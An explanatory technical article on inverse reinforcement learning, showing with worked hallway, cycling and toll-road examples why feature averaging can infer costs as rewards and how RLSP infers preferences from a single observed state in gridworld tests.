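# When simple methods of inferring rewards from human behaviour get people's preferences wrong

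## Inferring a person's rewards and costs from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the area of machine learning that tries to work out what an agent wants from what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes down a reward, which is a number that scores each outcome, and the learning system searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL starts with the behaviour and tries to infer the reward. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) first stated the problem formally, though economists had long faced a similar one when they tried to infer people's preferences from their purchases.

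Suppose a household robot starts work in the home of someone who has given it no instructions, but it can watch her for a while. When she comes in from the garden, she usually walks round the pale carpet in the hall, although walking across it is shorter. When the way round is very long, she tends to cross. Copying her steps would help the robot little, because it has its own jobs to do and will meet rooms and routes that she never used while it was watching. It needs to infer how bad she considers crossing the carpet compared with a minute of walking.

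In *Modeling Human Behavior*, Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2022) also distinguish imitation learning, which fits a model directly to the observed behaviour, from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which first estimates the feedback that produced it. Asking people what trade-offs they make often doesn't help. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) remark that they can drive competently but could not write down how much weight a good driver gives to following distance, speed, pedestrians and lane changes.

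### States, features and weights

Most IRL research describes the person's surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on the earlier history. In the hall, a state might record where the owner is standing and whether the carpet is clean, and the actions are the steps she can take. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, so later rewards count for less. A policy gives the probability of each action in every state, so it fully describes how someone behaves.

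The reward function could in principle be a separate number for every state. That would be hopeless to learn in a real house, and so researchers usually describe each state by a short list of features, φ(s). A feature is a measured property such as the number of broken vases, or whether someone is standing on the carpet. The reward is then a weighted sum:

r(s) = θ·φ(s) = θ₁φ₁(s) + θ₂φ₂(s) + …

An IRL method has to find the weights θ. A positive weight marks something the person wants, and a negative weight marks a cost. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) modelled taxi drivers' road preferences this way, with turns and miles of each type of road as costs.

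Abbeel and Ng define a policy's feature expectations as the discounted total of each feature over time, averaged over everything that might happen under the policy. Because the reward is linear in the features, the policy's expected total reward is the sum of these expectations, each multiplied by its weight. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore earn the same expected total, whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm uses this fact by looking for a policy whose feature expectations are close to the expert's. This guarantees performance close to the expert's, but they state that the algorithm may never recover the expert's true reward.

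That is good enough for imitation, but not for the robot in the hall, which has to act on the owner's preferences in situations where it cannot do what she does. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) separates these two uses of IRL and notes that it is crucial for the inferred reward to be faithful to an agent's preferences only when the aim is to understand those preferences.

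### Choosing well, apart from slips

Inferring rewards from behaviour requires an assumption about how the two are linked, called the human model. The simplest human model is that the person always acts optimally. But a large set of reward functions can make the same observed policy optimal, a problem that *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* calls degeneracy. For example, if the reward is zero everywhere, no action is better than any other, so every behaviour is optimal. The paper's heuristic is to pick a reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. A second problem is that people make mistakes, so there may be no sensible reward under which their behaviour is optimal.

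The usual repair is to assume that the person is noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational. Let Q(s, a) be the expected discounted total of reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. The noisily rational person picks actions with probability

P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ open to her in that state. Better actions are likelier, but every action has some chance. The number β sets how closely she follows her own interests. Take two actions whose values differ by 1. At β = 0 she picks between them at random. At β = 1 she picks the better one 73% of the time, at β = 5 more than 99% of the time, and as β grows without limit she becomes the perfect optimiser of the simplest model. Since β multiplies Q, a person with large weights and a small β behaves exactly like a person with small weights and a large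 β. Behaviour under this rule fixes the overall size of the weights only for someone who already knows β.

Ziebart and colleagues applied the rule to whole paths rather than single actions, so that the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Their example has three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch of road. If the rule applies to paths, each route has a probability of one third. If it applies to actions, the driver first chooses between two roads, so the separate route has a probability of one half and the other two have one quarter each. A method that assumes the wrong version would mistake an effect of the street layout for a preference.

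In 2010, Ziebart introduced another variant, maximum causal entropy, for environments that involve chance. In this model, a person maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping her choices random, and she allows for the randomness of her own later choices when she estimates an action's value. Skalse and Abate give the example of a traveller who takes the slower direct train because the faster route requires connections that she might miss. They count optimality, Boltzmann rationality and causal entropy as the three standard human models, on which most IRL algorithms are based.

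Given a human model, the weights can be found by maximum likelihood: choose the θ under which the observed behaviour would have been most probable. The hall will do as an example. Let β = 1, and let each trip be a single choice between going across the carpet and going round it, with one weight for each extra minute of walking and one for each crossing. On 100 days the way round takes 2 minutes longer, and the owner takes it 73 times. On another 100 days some furniture is in the way, the detour takes 6 minutes, and she takes it only 27 times. Under the noisy rule the logarithm of the odds of going round equals the difference in value between the two routes. The logarithm of 73/27 is about 1 and that of 27/73 about −1, which gives two equations:

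2θ(minute) − θ(crossing) = 1

6θ(minute) − θ(crossing) = −1

The solution is −0.5 per minute and −2 per crossing. She minds one crossing as much as four minutes of walking.

The first 100 days alone would have been consistent with many different answers. Weights of 0 per minute and −1 per crossing fit those days perfectly, but so do weights of +0.5 per minute and 0 per crossing, which describe someone who enjoys walking and does not care about the carpet.

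Real problems have too many states to solve with two equations, so the method moves towards the best weights in small steps. For their path model, Ziebart and colleagues showed that the direction of each step is the feature counts the person produced minus the counts the model predicts under the current weights. If she crosses the carpet less often than predicted, the weight on crossings goes down. The method stops when the two sets of counts match.

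In the hall, the owner crosses on exactly half of the 200 days, which may look like indifference. Someone who minded the minutes as much as she does, but did not mind the carpet at all, would have crossed on about 84% of them. Her dislike of the carpet is visible only when her behaviour is compared with that expected rate. Calculating the rate requires information about what else she could have done and how she chooses, and simple methods tend to include too little of it.

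### Baselines

A baseline is a simple method that a proposed method must beat to be worth preferring. Abbeel and Ng compared their algorithm with three baselines on a simulated grid of 128 by 128 cells. The first repeated the expert's action in any state where it had already seen the expert and acted at random elsewhere. The second took the expert's most frequent action in each region of the grid. The third chose actions at random in each region, in the proportions that the expert had used there.

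Ziebart and colleagues tested their maximum entropy method on over 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. The simplest baseline assumed that drivers take the fastest route. On trips held back from training, its predicted routes shared 72.4% of their distance with the routes the drivers took, compared with 78.8% for the maximum entropy method. The next-best method, which assumed noise in each individual action, reached 77.7%.

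These differences in route prediction were statistically significant, but nobody knows a Pittsburgh taxi driver's true weights, so the test could not show whether the inferred costs of turns and side streets were right. When two features usually occur together, as fast roads and wide roads do, a method can predict well even if it puts the weight on the wrong one. The best-known baseline for inferring the reward itself sets each weight to the average value of its feature in the observed behaviour. It needs no human model, but it can give a positive weight to a feature the person wants to avoid.

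### Which differences count as errors

Not every gap between the inferred reward and the true one is a mistake. Multiply all of the owner's weights by ten and a crossing still costs as much as four minutes, so the best route is the same on every day. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that a less obvious change is just as harmless. Assign any number Φ(s) to each state, called its potential, and add

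γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every move from a state s to a next state s′. This is potential shaping. Along any course of events the added terms cancel one another, because what a person gains on entering a state she pays back, with discounting, on leaving it. All that remains is −Φ of the state where she started, and she cannot change that by acting differently.

With γ = 0.9 and a potential of 10 for the kitchen and 0 for everywhere else, the new reward adds 9 for entering the kitchen, subtracts 1 for each further step spent there and subtracts 10 for leaving. After discounting, a visit with one step of waiting adds 9 − 0.9 − 8.1 = 0, and the person's best policy does not change. Someone who saw these numbers in a learned reward might still conclude that she loves entering kitchens and dreads leaving them. Ng and colleagues also proved conversely that, unless one knows more about the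 particular MDP, any other kind of change can make a policy look best when it is not.

Skalse and Abate showed that, in a known MDP, two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping, and shifts of reward among the possible next states that leave each action's expected reward unchanged.

This bears on identifiability, which means that only one reward function is compatible with the behaviour, given the human model. More than one nearly always is, but in practice this is a problem only if the compatible reward functions differ in ways that aren't harmless. Noisily rational behaviour leaves only harmless differences. Skalse and Abate prove that an unlimited quantity of such behaviour, with β known, determines the reward up to potential shaping and the shifts among next states.

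The robot would learn less if the owner never slipped. She would always go round when the detour took two minutes and always go across when it took six, so the robot could conclude only that avoiding a crossing is worth between two and six minutes to her. The estimate of four minutes comes from how often she slips, so its accuracy depends on the assumption about how she slips.

Both results also require the robot to use the reward in the surroundings where it learned it, and Skalse and Abate show that the guarantee can fail if the surroundings change. But Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove that, for maximum entropy behaviour, observing the same person under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can resolve the ambiguity.

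There are two kinds of harmful error. In a sign error, the method infers that a cost is a benefit, or the reverse. In a size error, the sign is right but the ratio between two weights is wrong. The table shows the effect of each error in the hall. In every row, the robot takes the best route under the inferred weights, and the entries give the regret, which is the true reward lost by not taking the route that is best for the owner.

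| Inferred weights (per minute, per crossing) | Way round is 3 minutes longer | Way round is 6 minutes longer | Way round is 1 minute shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5, −2 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −5, −20 (all ten times too large) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5, −0.5 (crossing too cheap) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5, −10 (crossing too dear) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| −0.5, +2 (sign reversed) | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 |

The robot that underestimates the owner's dislike of carpet crossings has still correctly inferred that the owner dislikes them. But it estimates that the owner would accept a detour of only one minute to avoid a crossing, when the owner would accept four, so it walks over the carpet to save three minutes. When the detour takes less than one minute or more than four, the error doesn't change the robot's choice. How much a wrong ratio matters therefore depends on the choices the robot faces, and a test that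 contains only these easy choices won't reveal the error.

The sign error does no worse than this in the first two situations. In the last column, though, it makes the robot go out of its way to do what the owner was avoiding, and a robot with nothing else to do would pace back and forth across the carpet. The size of the weight still matters, because reversing the sign of something she hardly minds may do less harm than being wrong by a factor of four about something she minds a lot. Numerical closeness between reward functions is also a poor guide to the harm an error does. Skalse and Abate point out that a reward function and its exact negative can be arbitrarily close if both are small enough, yet still rank every pair of policies of unequal value in opposite order.

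## Why averaging the features of observed behaviour can turn a cost into a reward

In the hall, the owner crosses the carpet on half of the 200 days and walks an average of 1.54 extra minutes per trip. Feature averaging would use 0.5 and 1.54 as her reward weights, which would mean she likes crossing the carpet and likes a minute of extra walking about three times as much. Her true weights are −2 for the carpet and −0.5 for each extra minute, so both signs are wrong even though the averages are accurate. Watching her for longer would not help, because the averages would converge to the same positive values.

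### How the method works

A compact definition comes from research on a harder problem. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past*, tried to infer a reward from a snapshot of a place where somebody had been acting, without seeing the actions. Their main algorithm reconstructs those actions. For comparison they also ran a version that ignores time and takes the weights straight from the observed state s₀:

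θ = φ(s₀) / ‖φ(s₀)‖

Here ‖φ(s₀)‖ is the length of the feature vector, the square root of the sum of the squared features. A state with features (3, 4) has length 5, so its weights are (0.6, 0.8). When there are several observed states, Lindner and colleagues average the feature vectors and call this version AverageFeatures. They reason that a state reached by someone who acts optimally probably has a high reward, so a robot should try to keep the world similar to it.

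The formula does this well in one respect, since no other weights of length one give s₀ as high a reward. But other states can earn more under the same weights. With weights (0.6, 0.8), a state with features (3, 4) earns 5 and one with features (6, 8) earns 10. If the person could have reached (6, 8) just as easily and chose (3, 4), she probably doesn't have these weights. Feature averaging gives the same weights whether or not she could have reached (6, 8).

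Lindner and colleagues also tried a variant called Waypoints, which keeps the observed states separate. It treats each of them as a point that a good policy might pass through, and it rewards the robot for being near any one of them:

R(s) = maxᵢ φ(s₀ⁱ)·φ(s) / ‖φ(s₀ⁱ)‖

where s₀ⁱ is the i-th observed state. With one observed state this is feature averaging again. With several, a state that occurred once counts as much as a state that occurred a thousand times, so Waypoints discards the frequencies on which the correct estimate in the hall depended. "Near" is also a loose description, because the formula multiplies features together and a state with more of everything can score higher than an exact match. If no feature can be negative, neither method can ever identify a cost.

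### What the average leaves out

Suppose that a noisily rational person with β = 1 chooses among a fixed list of options, and let xⱼ be the features of option j. The logarithm of the probability that she picks option i is

log P(i) = θ·xᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(θ·xⱼ)

The first term is the reward of the option she picked. The second term grows with the rewards of all the options on the list. Weights therefore explain her choice well only if they make the picked option good relative to the others, and weights that make every option equally good predict her choice no better than a random guess.

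Feature averaging is maximum likelihood without the second term, which accounts for the alternatives. Over many choices, what remains averages out to θ·x̄, where x̄ is the average of the features she picked. This expression has no maximum, since larger weights in the same direction always increase it, so the length of the weights has to be fixed. Among weights of length one, the best are x̄/‖x̄‖.

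The gradient, which is the direction in which the log-likelihood rises fastest, has the same form here as in the path model of Ziebart and colleagues. Bierlaire, in *Maximum likelihood estimation*, derives it for the logit model, as economists call this choice rule. Per observed choice, it is

x̄ − Σⱼ P(j)xⱼ

or the observed average minus the average that the model predicts. At θ = 0 every option has the same reward and so the same probability, and the prediction is the average under random choice. Call this average m. A search that starts from zero weights first moves in the direction x̄ − m. Feature averaging keeps x̄ and drops m.

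The gradient gives a direction but not a distance. Newton's method finds both by using the curvature of the log-likelihood as well, and Bierlaire's second derivatives show that the curvature is minus the covariance matrix of the features. This matrix, C, contains the variance of each feature among the options. For each pair of features it also contains a covariance, which is positive if the two tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. One Newton step from zero gives

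θ ≈ C⁻¹(x̄ − m)

With a single feature, this means dividing the difference by the variance. With several, the inverse matrix C⁻¹ also separates the effects of features that tend to occur together. One step gives only an approximation, which further steps improve. Bierlaire cites McFadden's 1974 result that, under fairly weak conditions, this log-likelihood has no local maxima where an uphill search could get stuck.

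Someone moving through a house or a city makes a sequence of decisions, each of which affects the next. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same gradient for this case, with discounted feature totals in place of x̄ and the prediction, but they start by asking which policy is the most random among those whose feature expectations match the person's. The reward weights enter their derivation as penalties for failing to match, so each weight measures how strongly a random actor must be pushed towards or away from a feature for the totals to agree. If random behaviour already produces the observed totals, all the weights can be zero. Feature averaging can't return zero weights, and would give an indifferent person the weights m/‖m‖, which have the same length as everyone else's.

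Calculating m takes more information in a sequential problem. With zero weights, Gleave and Toyer's model picks each action equally often when every state offers the same number of actions, while the path model of Ziebart and colleagues makes every path equally likely. Both calculations require knowing where each action leads. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, point out that without this knowledge it is hard to tell whether people created a feature of the observed state. Feature averaging doesn't require this knowledge, which makes it easier to use, but it credits the person with things she never influenced. If there are eight coat hooks in the hall whatever she does, averaging gives coat hooks a positive weight, and a larger one than it gives anything that happens once or twice a day.

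Abbeel and Ng made a comparison of this kind in 2004, in the first round of their algorithm, where the weights point from the feature expectations of an arbitrarily chosen policy to those of the expert. The arbitrary policy is a poor substitute for random behaviour, and if it avoids some cost more thoroughly than the expert does, the first estimate treats that cost as a reward. This does little harm when the goal is imitation, because later rounds bring in other policies.

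### Three routes and one cost

Two small examples show what each part of the Newton formula contributes. Both are invented, and the arithmetic comes from no published study.

A cyclist can ride to work by three routes, which cross one, two and three busy roads. Each crossing has a weight of −1, and nothing else about the routes matters to her. Under the noisy rule she takes them with probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so on an average trip she crosses

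0.665 × 1 + 0.245 × 2 + 0.090 × 3 ≈ 1.425

busy roads. Feature averaging turns this into a liking for busy roads. Since there is only one feature, rescaling to length one makes the weight exactly +1. A cyclist who enjoyed busy roads as much as this one dislikes them would cross 2.575 of them per trip, and averaging would give her +1 as well. It would also give +1 to someone who picked her route by rolling a die.

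Choosing at random among the three routes gives an average of 2 crossings per trip. Subtracting that from the observed average gives 1.425 − 2 = −0.575, which has the right sign. Dividing by 2/3, the variance of the number of crossings across the three routes, completes one Newton step and gives an estimate of −0.86. A second step brings it to −0.99.

Now suppose that a programmer subtracts three from each route's number of crossings, so that the feature is x − 3 instead of x. The three routes have the values −2, −1 and 0. With the weight still at −1, the reward of every route goes up by the same amount, so the cyclist chooses each route with the same probability as before. But the observed average is now −1.575, and feature averaging gives a weight of −1, so the sign has flipped even though the cyclist's behaviour hasn't changed. The average under random choice also falls by three, to −1,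 so the difference is still −0.575 and the Newton estimate is still −0.86.

### Tolls that come with fast roads

Subtracting the random-choice average is enough for the cyclist, but it can fail when there is more than one feature. A driver has ten routes to choose from, each either fast or slow and either tolled or free. Her weights are 3 for a fast route and −1 for a toll.

| Kind of route | Features (fast, toll) | Number of routes | Reward | Probability of each route | Probability of the whole kind |
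|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow and free | (0, 0) | 4 | 0 | 1.9% | 7.4% |
| Fast with a toll | (1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 13.7% | 54.7% |
| Fast and free | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 37.2% | 37.2% |
| Slow with a toll | (0, 1) | 1 | −1 | 0.7% | 0.7% |

She takes a fast route on 91.9% of her trips and pays a toll on 55.4% of them, so the observed average is (0.919, 0.554). Subtracting the average for random choice, (0.5, 0.5), still leaves the toll with a positive value of 0.054. She pays tolls more often than someone who picks routes at random because four of the five fast routes charge one, while only one of the five slow routes does.

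The driver's dislike of tolls shows when we compare routes of the same speed. Among the fast routes, she takes the free one 2.7 times as often as any single toll route. A driver who cared as much about speed but did not mind tolls would pay a toll on 77% of trips.

The inverse covariance matrix makes this adjustment. Among the ten routes each feature has a variance of 0.25, and the covariance between them is 0.15. The inverse matrix has 6.25 on the diagonal and −3.75 elsewhere, which gives

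θ(fast) ≈ 6.25 × 0.419 − 3.75 × 0.054 ≈ 2.4

θ(toll) ≈ 6.25 × 0.054 − 3.75 × 0.419 ≈ −1.2

Both signs are now right, but the ratio is still wrong. A fast route appears to be worth about two tolls, when it is worth three to her. More Newton steps correct this, and the third gives estimates of 2.99 and −1.00.

Waypoints also goes wrong here. Once the driver has used both kinds of fast route, the formula gives a reward of 1 to the fast free route and √2 (about 1.41) to a fast route with a toll. The route she takes most often therefore gets a lower reward than four routes she takes less often. Neither formula can give the slow free routes a reward, because their feature vector has length zero and both formulas divide by that length.

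### When averaging gets the sign wrong

Rearranging the Newton step gives an approximation for the observed average itself:

x̄ ≈ m + Cθ

For the toll, this approximation adds three terms: the average toll under random choice, the variance of the toll times the weight on the toll, and the covariance of the toll with speed times the weight on speed. Only the second term reflects how the person feels about tolls, so the other two can give the inferred weight on the toll the wrong sign. The approximation is good for weak preferences and rough for weights as large as 3.

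A cost that is hard to avoid has a large positive value when choices are random. Even if the cyclist never made a mistake, she would cross one busy road on every trip, so averaging would still give crossings a positive weight. Costs of this kind are common in real data. Ziebart and colleagues describe each taxi trip by 22 counts, which are the miles driven on each category of road and the number of turns of each type. None of the counts can be negative, and every trip covers some miles, so averaging would have implied that Pittsburgh's taxi drivers liked long distances, and also hard left turns if they made any. The maximum entropy method instead learned costs for miles and turns, plus a fixed cost of 1.4 seconds for each road segment, which penalises paths made up of many short roads.

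The problem gets worse as the person's choices get noisier. A cyclist with β = 0.1 would cross 1.93 busy roads per trip, which is almost the average for random choices. With several features, the averaged weights of a very noisy person approach m/‖m‖, so they depend almost entirely on the road network rather than on her preferences.

A badly placed zero point can have the same effect. The cyclist's behaviour doesn't show whether x or x − 3 describes a route better, yet that choice decides the sign of the weight. If the programmer counts the busy roads that a route avoids, averaging correctly gives a positive weight to avoiding them. Lindner and colleagues note a similar problem in one of their tests, where averaging ignored a vase because the feature counted broken vases instead of intact ones. A programmer who already knows which outcomes are good can define every feature so that more is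 better. The averages will then have the right signs, but those signs will come from the programmer's knowledge rather than the observed behaviour.

Correlation between features is harder to see in advance. Even if m is zero, or someone has subtracted it, a cost looks like a benefit whenever the covariance term is larger than the cost's own term. For the driver, the approximate values are 0.15 × 3 = 0.45 for the covariance term and 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 for the toll's own term. The feature most likely to be mistaken for a benefit is therefore a small cost that a person often has to accept to get something she wants a lot. Spending a battery to keep a toy train running is a cost of this kind, and averaging failed that test too.

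A negative covariance between two features can hide a cost completely. In the hall, the owner walks the extra minutes only on trips when she avoids the carpet. If she chose at random, she would cross it on half of the days, exactly as she does now, so subtracting the random averages from the observed ones leaves 0 for crossings and 1.54 − 2 = −0.46 for minutes. Multiplying these differences by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which has to be calculated from the options open to her on each day and averaged over the two kinds of day, gives −0.46 per minute and −1.84 per crossing. The weights are slightly too small, but a crossing is again as bad as four minutes of walking.

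No calculation can separate the weights of two features that always occur together. If every fast road had a toll and every slow road were free, the driver's choices would depend only on the sum of her two weights, and the matrix C would have no inverse. Weights of (3, −1) and (1, 1) would both fit her choices perfectly. Someone using the second pair would get the sign of the toll's weight wrong and couldn't notice the error until a free fast road opened.

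Overlapping features aren't always a problem, though. Ziebart and colleagues sort every road segment by type, by speed and by number of lanes, so the miles in the type categories add up to the same total as the miles in the speed categories. Adding a second per mile to every type and subtracting a second per mile from every speed would therefore leave the cost of every route unchanged. This ambiguity is harmless as long as every new road also gets one type, one speed and one lane category.

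### When only the size is wrong

Units are the simplest cause of size errors. Suppose a feature measures distance in kilometres and its observed average is 2. In metres, the average is 2,000. The weight per metre should be a thousandth of the weight per kilometre, but averaging makes it a thousand times larger. Before the rescaling to length one, the contribution of distance to the reward therefore grows by a factor of a million. Subtracting the random-choice average doesn't solve this, because the difference also grows by a factor of a thousand. Using the inverse covariance does, because it divides that difference by a variance that grows by a factor of a million, which makes the weight a thousandth as large.

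The same correction is necessary when two features have the same unit but one varies more among the options, because choices can reveal a preference only where the options differ. If most routes have nearly the same number of traffic lights, even a driver who hates them will encounter about as many as if she chose routes at random, so her dislike will look mild unless we correct for the variance.

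Strong preferences cause a size error that one Newton step doesn't fully remove. Suppose a person makes two unrelated yes-or-no choices, with yes coded as +1 and no as −1, and her weights are 3 and 1. She says yes to the first 99.8% of the time and to the second 88% of the time. The averages are 0.995 and 0.762, so a preference that is three times as strong looks only 1.3 times as strong. This happens because once she says yes almost every time, a stronger preference barely changes the average. With weights of 0.3 and 0.1, the averages are 0.291 and 0.100, and their ratio of 2.9 is nearly right. Repeated Newton steps recover the true weights in both cases, because they use the gap between the observed average and the average predicted by the current weights, not only the gap from random choice.

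### When averaging gives the right answer

The approximation x̄ ≈ m + Cθ also shows when averaging works. If every feature would average zero under random choice, and the features have equal variances and no covariance, then x̄ is approximately proportional to θ for weak preferences. The constant of proportionality doesn't matter, because rescaling to length one removes it. For strong preferences, the averages can have the right signs but the wrong ratios, as with the two yes-or-no choices. The one case where x̄ is exactly proportional to θ at any strength of preference is when the person chooses by the noisy rule from so many options that the options' features follow a normal distribution with mean zero, equal variances and no correlation.

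Averaging also partly works when the features are labels for mutually exclusive options, because it can rank the options correctly. Suppose someone picks one of three rooms to sit in, all equally easy to reach, and the rooms have weights 0, 1 and 2. She picks them with probabilities 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665, which are also the feature averages. All three are positive, but this doesn't matter here because only the differences between the weights affect her choice. The averages put the rooms in the right order but get the gaps wrong, since the true gaps are equal and the averaged ones are 0.155 and 0.420. The order can also be wrong if some rooms are easier to reach than others. Someone who has to walk through the dining room to get anywhere will spend time there even if she doesn't like it.

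In practice, a programmer could try to meet these conditions by centring and rescaling the features against random behaviour. Lindner and colleagues may have done something like this by accident in some of their experiments. For their simulated robots, they used features that a neural network, a variational autoencoder, had learned from 100 runs of a random policy. Standard training pulls such a network's features towards a mean of zero, equal variances and no correlation over the training data, which here was random behaviour. When the task was to make a simulated cheetah run backwards, the averaging method, given a single observed state, led to an average return of 12,443, close to the 13,361 of a policy trained on the true reward. The centring and rescaling may explain this result, but that is a guess, and Lindner and colleagues did not test it. They had cut the strength of the pull to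 a thousandth of its usual value, which weakens the explanation, and they suggest instead that a single state specifies the running task very well.

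## Reconstructing the person's past actions, and how averaging compares

Lindner and colleagues compared feature averaging with a method that reconstructs what the person must have done before the robot arrived. Their method extends Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), which Shah and colleagues published in 2019. RLSP infers a reward from a single state of the world, without seeing anyone act.

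Suppose a robot starts work in a room with an intact vase on the floor, on the shortest path between two doors. Nobody has told the robot about the vase, but if the owner, Alice, didn't care about it, she would probably have knocked it over by now. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) explains that keeping the vase intact takes effort, so it happens under few reward functions, and an intact vase is evidence that Alice wanted it intact. A vase gathers dust under almost any reward function, so the dust reveals little about her preferences. If there were one feature for the vase being intact and another for it being dusty, feature averaging would reward the robot for both.

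### How RLSP works

RLSP assumes that Alice acted for T steps and that the observed state, s₀, is the last one she reached. It models her behaviour with maximum causal entropy, a version of noisy rationality. The robot has to know how every action changes the world, and either Alice's starting state or a probability for each possible starting state.

A history, τ, is one complete sequence of states and actions. Many histories could have ended in s₀, and the robot doesn't know which of them happened, so RLSP adds up their probabilities:

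P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(τ | θ)

The sum covers every history of T steps that ends in s₀. RLSP looks for the weights θ that maximize this sum.

An intact vase reveals more about Alice's preferences the more chances she has had to break it. Suppose she has crossed the room ten times, each time making a noisy choice, with β = 1, between walking straight over the vase and going round it, which lowers her reward by 1 because of the extra effort. If she doesn't mind breaking the vase, she goes round with probability 0.27 on each trip, and the vase survives all ten trips about once in 500,000 cases. If breaking it would lower her reward by 4, she goes round with probability 0.95, and the vase survives all ten trips with probability 0.62. An intact vase is therefore about 300,000 times as likely under the second reward. After a single trip, it would be only 3.5 times as likely. If the vase were in a corner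 she never passes, it would be intact under either reward, so the robot would learn nothing from it.

In this example, raising the penalty for breaking the vase always makes an intact vase more likely, so maximising the likelihood alone would increase the penalty without limit. Shah and colleagues prevent this with a Gaussian prior centred on zero, which makes large weights improbable. The intact vase determines the sign of the weight, but the size depends partly on how wide the programmer makes the prior.

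As in the methods of the previous sections, the search for the best weights follows the gradient, which here is

∇ log P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(τ | s₀, θ) ∇ log P(τ | θ)

For each possible history, RLSP works out which change in the weights would make that history more likely. It then averages these changes, counting each in proportion to its history's probability given s₀ and the current weights. When each action has only one possible result, the gradient for a single history is the feature totals along that history minus the totals the model predicts from the same starting point. When results are partly random, Shah and colleagues add a correction for luck, because Alice chose each action before she knew its result.

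In the example, every history that ends with an intact vase contains 0 broken vases. With a weight of zero on broken vases, the model predicts that one would almost certainly be broken by the end, so the predicted count is close to 1. The observed count minus the predicted count is close to −1, so the weight goes down. Feature averaging uses the observed count but leaves out the predicted one, so it learns nothing about the vase.

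RLSP uses dynamic programming because there are too many possible histories to go through one at a time. With five possible actions at each step, there are about 95 trillion sequences of 20 actions. The algorithm moves forward one step at a time and stores, for each state, the probability of being there and the combined gradient of all the histories that lead there. This calculation is exact, but it requires a world small enough to list every state.

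### The gridworld tests

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in five gridworlds, which are simulated rooms made of squares. Each has a true reward and a specified reward, the instruction that Alice gives the robot, which usually leaves out something she cares about. The robot needs the specified reward because the inferred one usually rates s₀ highest, so a robot that followed it alone would often just stand still. Shah and colleagues add the two:

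θ(final) = θ(Alice) + λθ(specified)

The original experimenters tuned λ, the number that balances the specified reward against the inferred one, separately for each method. Lindner and colleagues reran the tests with averaging and with their own extension of RLSP, but multiplied the inferred reward by λ instead. They rescaled that reward and raised λ from zero until the robot's behaviour changed. This procedure relies on knowing that the specified reward alone leads to bad behaviour. They knew this because the tests were designed that way, but there would be no such guarantee for a robot in somebody's house.

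Shah and colleagues compared RLSP with three baselines. One simply follows the specified reward. Another penalises any deviation from the features of the observed state:

R(s) = θ(specified)·φ(s) − λ‖φ(s) − φ(s₀)‖

The third uses relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018. It penalises the robot for making states harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that the computation needed to estimate reachability in the obvious way grows with the square of the number of states, so a world with a thousand states has a million pairs to consider.

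The table shows the results when RLSP knows where Alice started. The averaging results come from Lindner and colleagues.

| Test | Specified reward only | Deviation penalty | Reachability penalty | RLSP | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the room | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| Batteries, easy version | Succeeds | Partly | Partly | Succeeds | Not reported |
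| Batteries, hard version | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |
| Apples | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Partly |
| Far-away vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | Infers nothing about the vase |

**Vase in the room.** The specified reward is 1 for standing at a purple door, and the true reward also subtracts 1 for a broken vase. A robot that follows the specified reward walks over the vase. With RLSP, the robot infers a negative weight on broken vases and walks around it. Both penalties also protect the vase, since breaking it changes a feature and makes every state with an intact vase unreachable. Averaging ignores the vase because the count of broken vases is zero, though Lindner and colleagues expect it would probably succeed if the feature counted unbroken vases instead.

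In the toy train example, a train runs round a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The specified reward again depends only on the door, while the true reward penalises broken vases and trains. Under the deviation penalty, the robot breaks the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it was in the observed state. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) identifies the general problem that comparing the world with its starting state can penalise changes the robot didn't cause. Relative reachability avoids this by comparing the world with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing.

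RLSP also avoids the train, and it gives no weight to the train's position because the position doesn't help explain the observed state. Averaging doesn't protect the train. The feature for a broken train is zero, so the averaging formula gives it no weight. The formula also gives a positive weight to the train's current position, which the train can only keep if it breaks.

In the batteries world, the train is unbreakable but stops after ten steps without a new battery. Alice started with two spare batteries, and one is left. The true reward is for being at the door and for the train running. The specified reward is the same as the true one in the easy version, but rewards only being at the door in the hard version. Both penalties treat using a battery as a side effect to avoid, so they fail in the hard version and succeed in the easy one only if the penalty is small.

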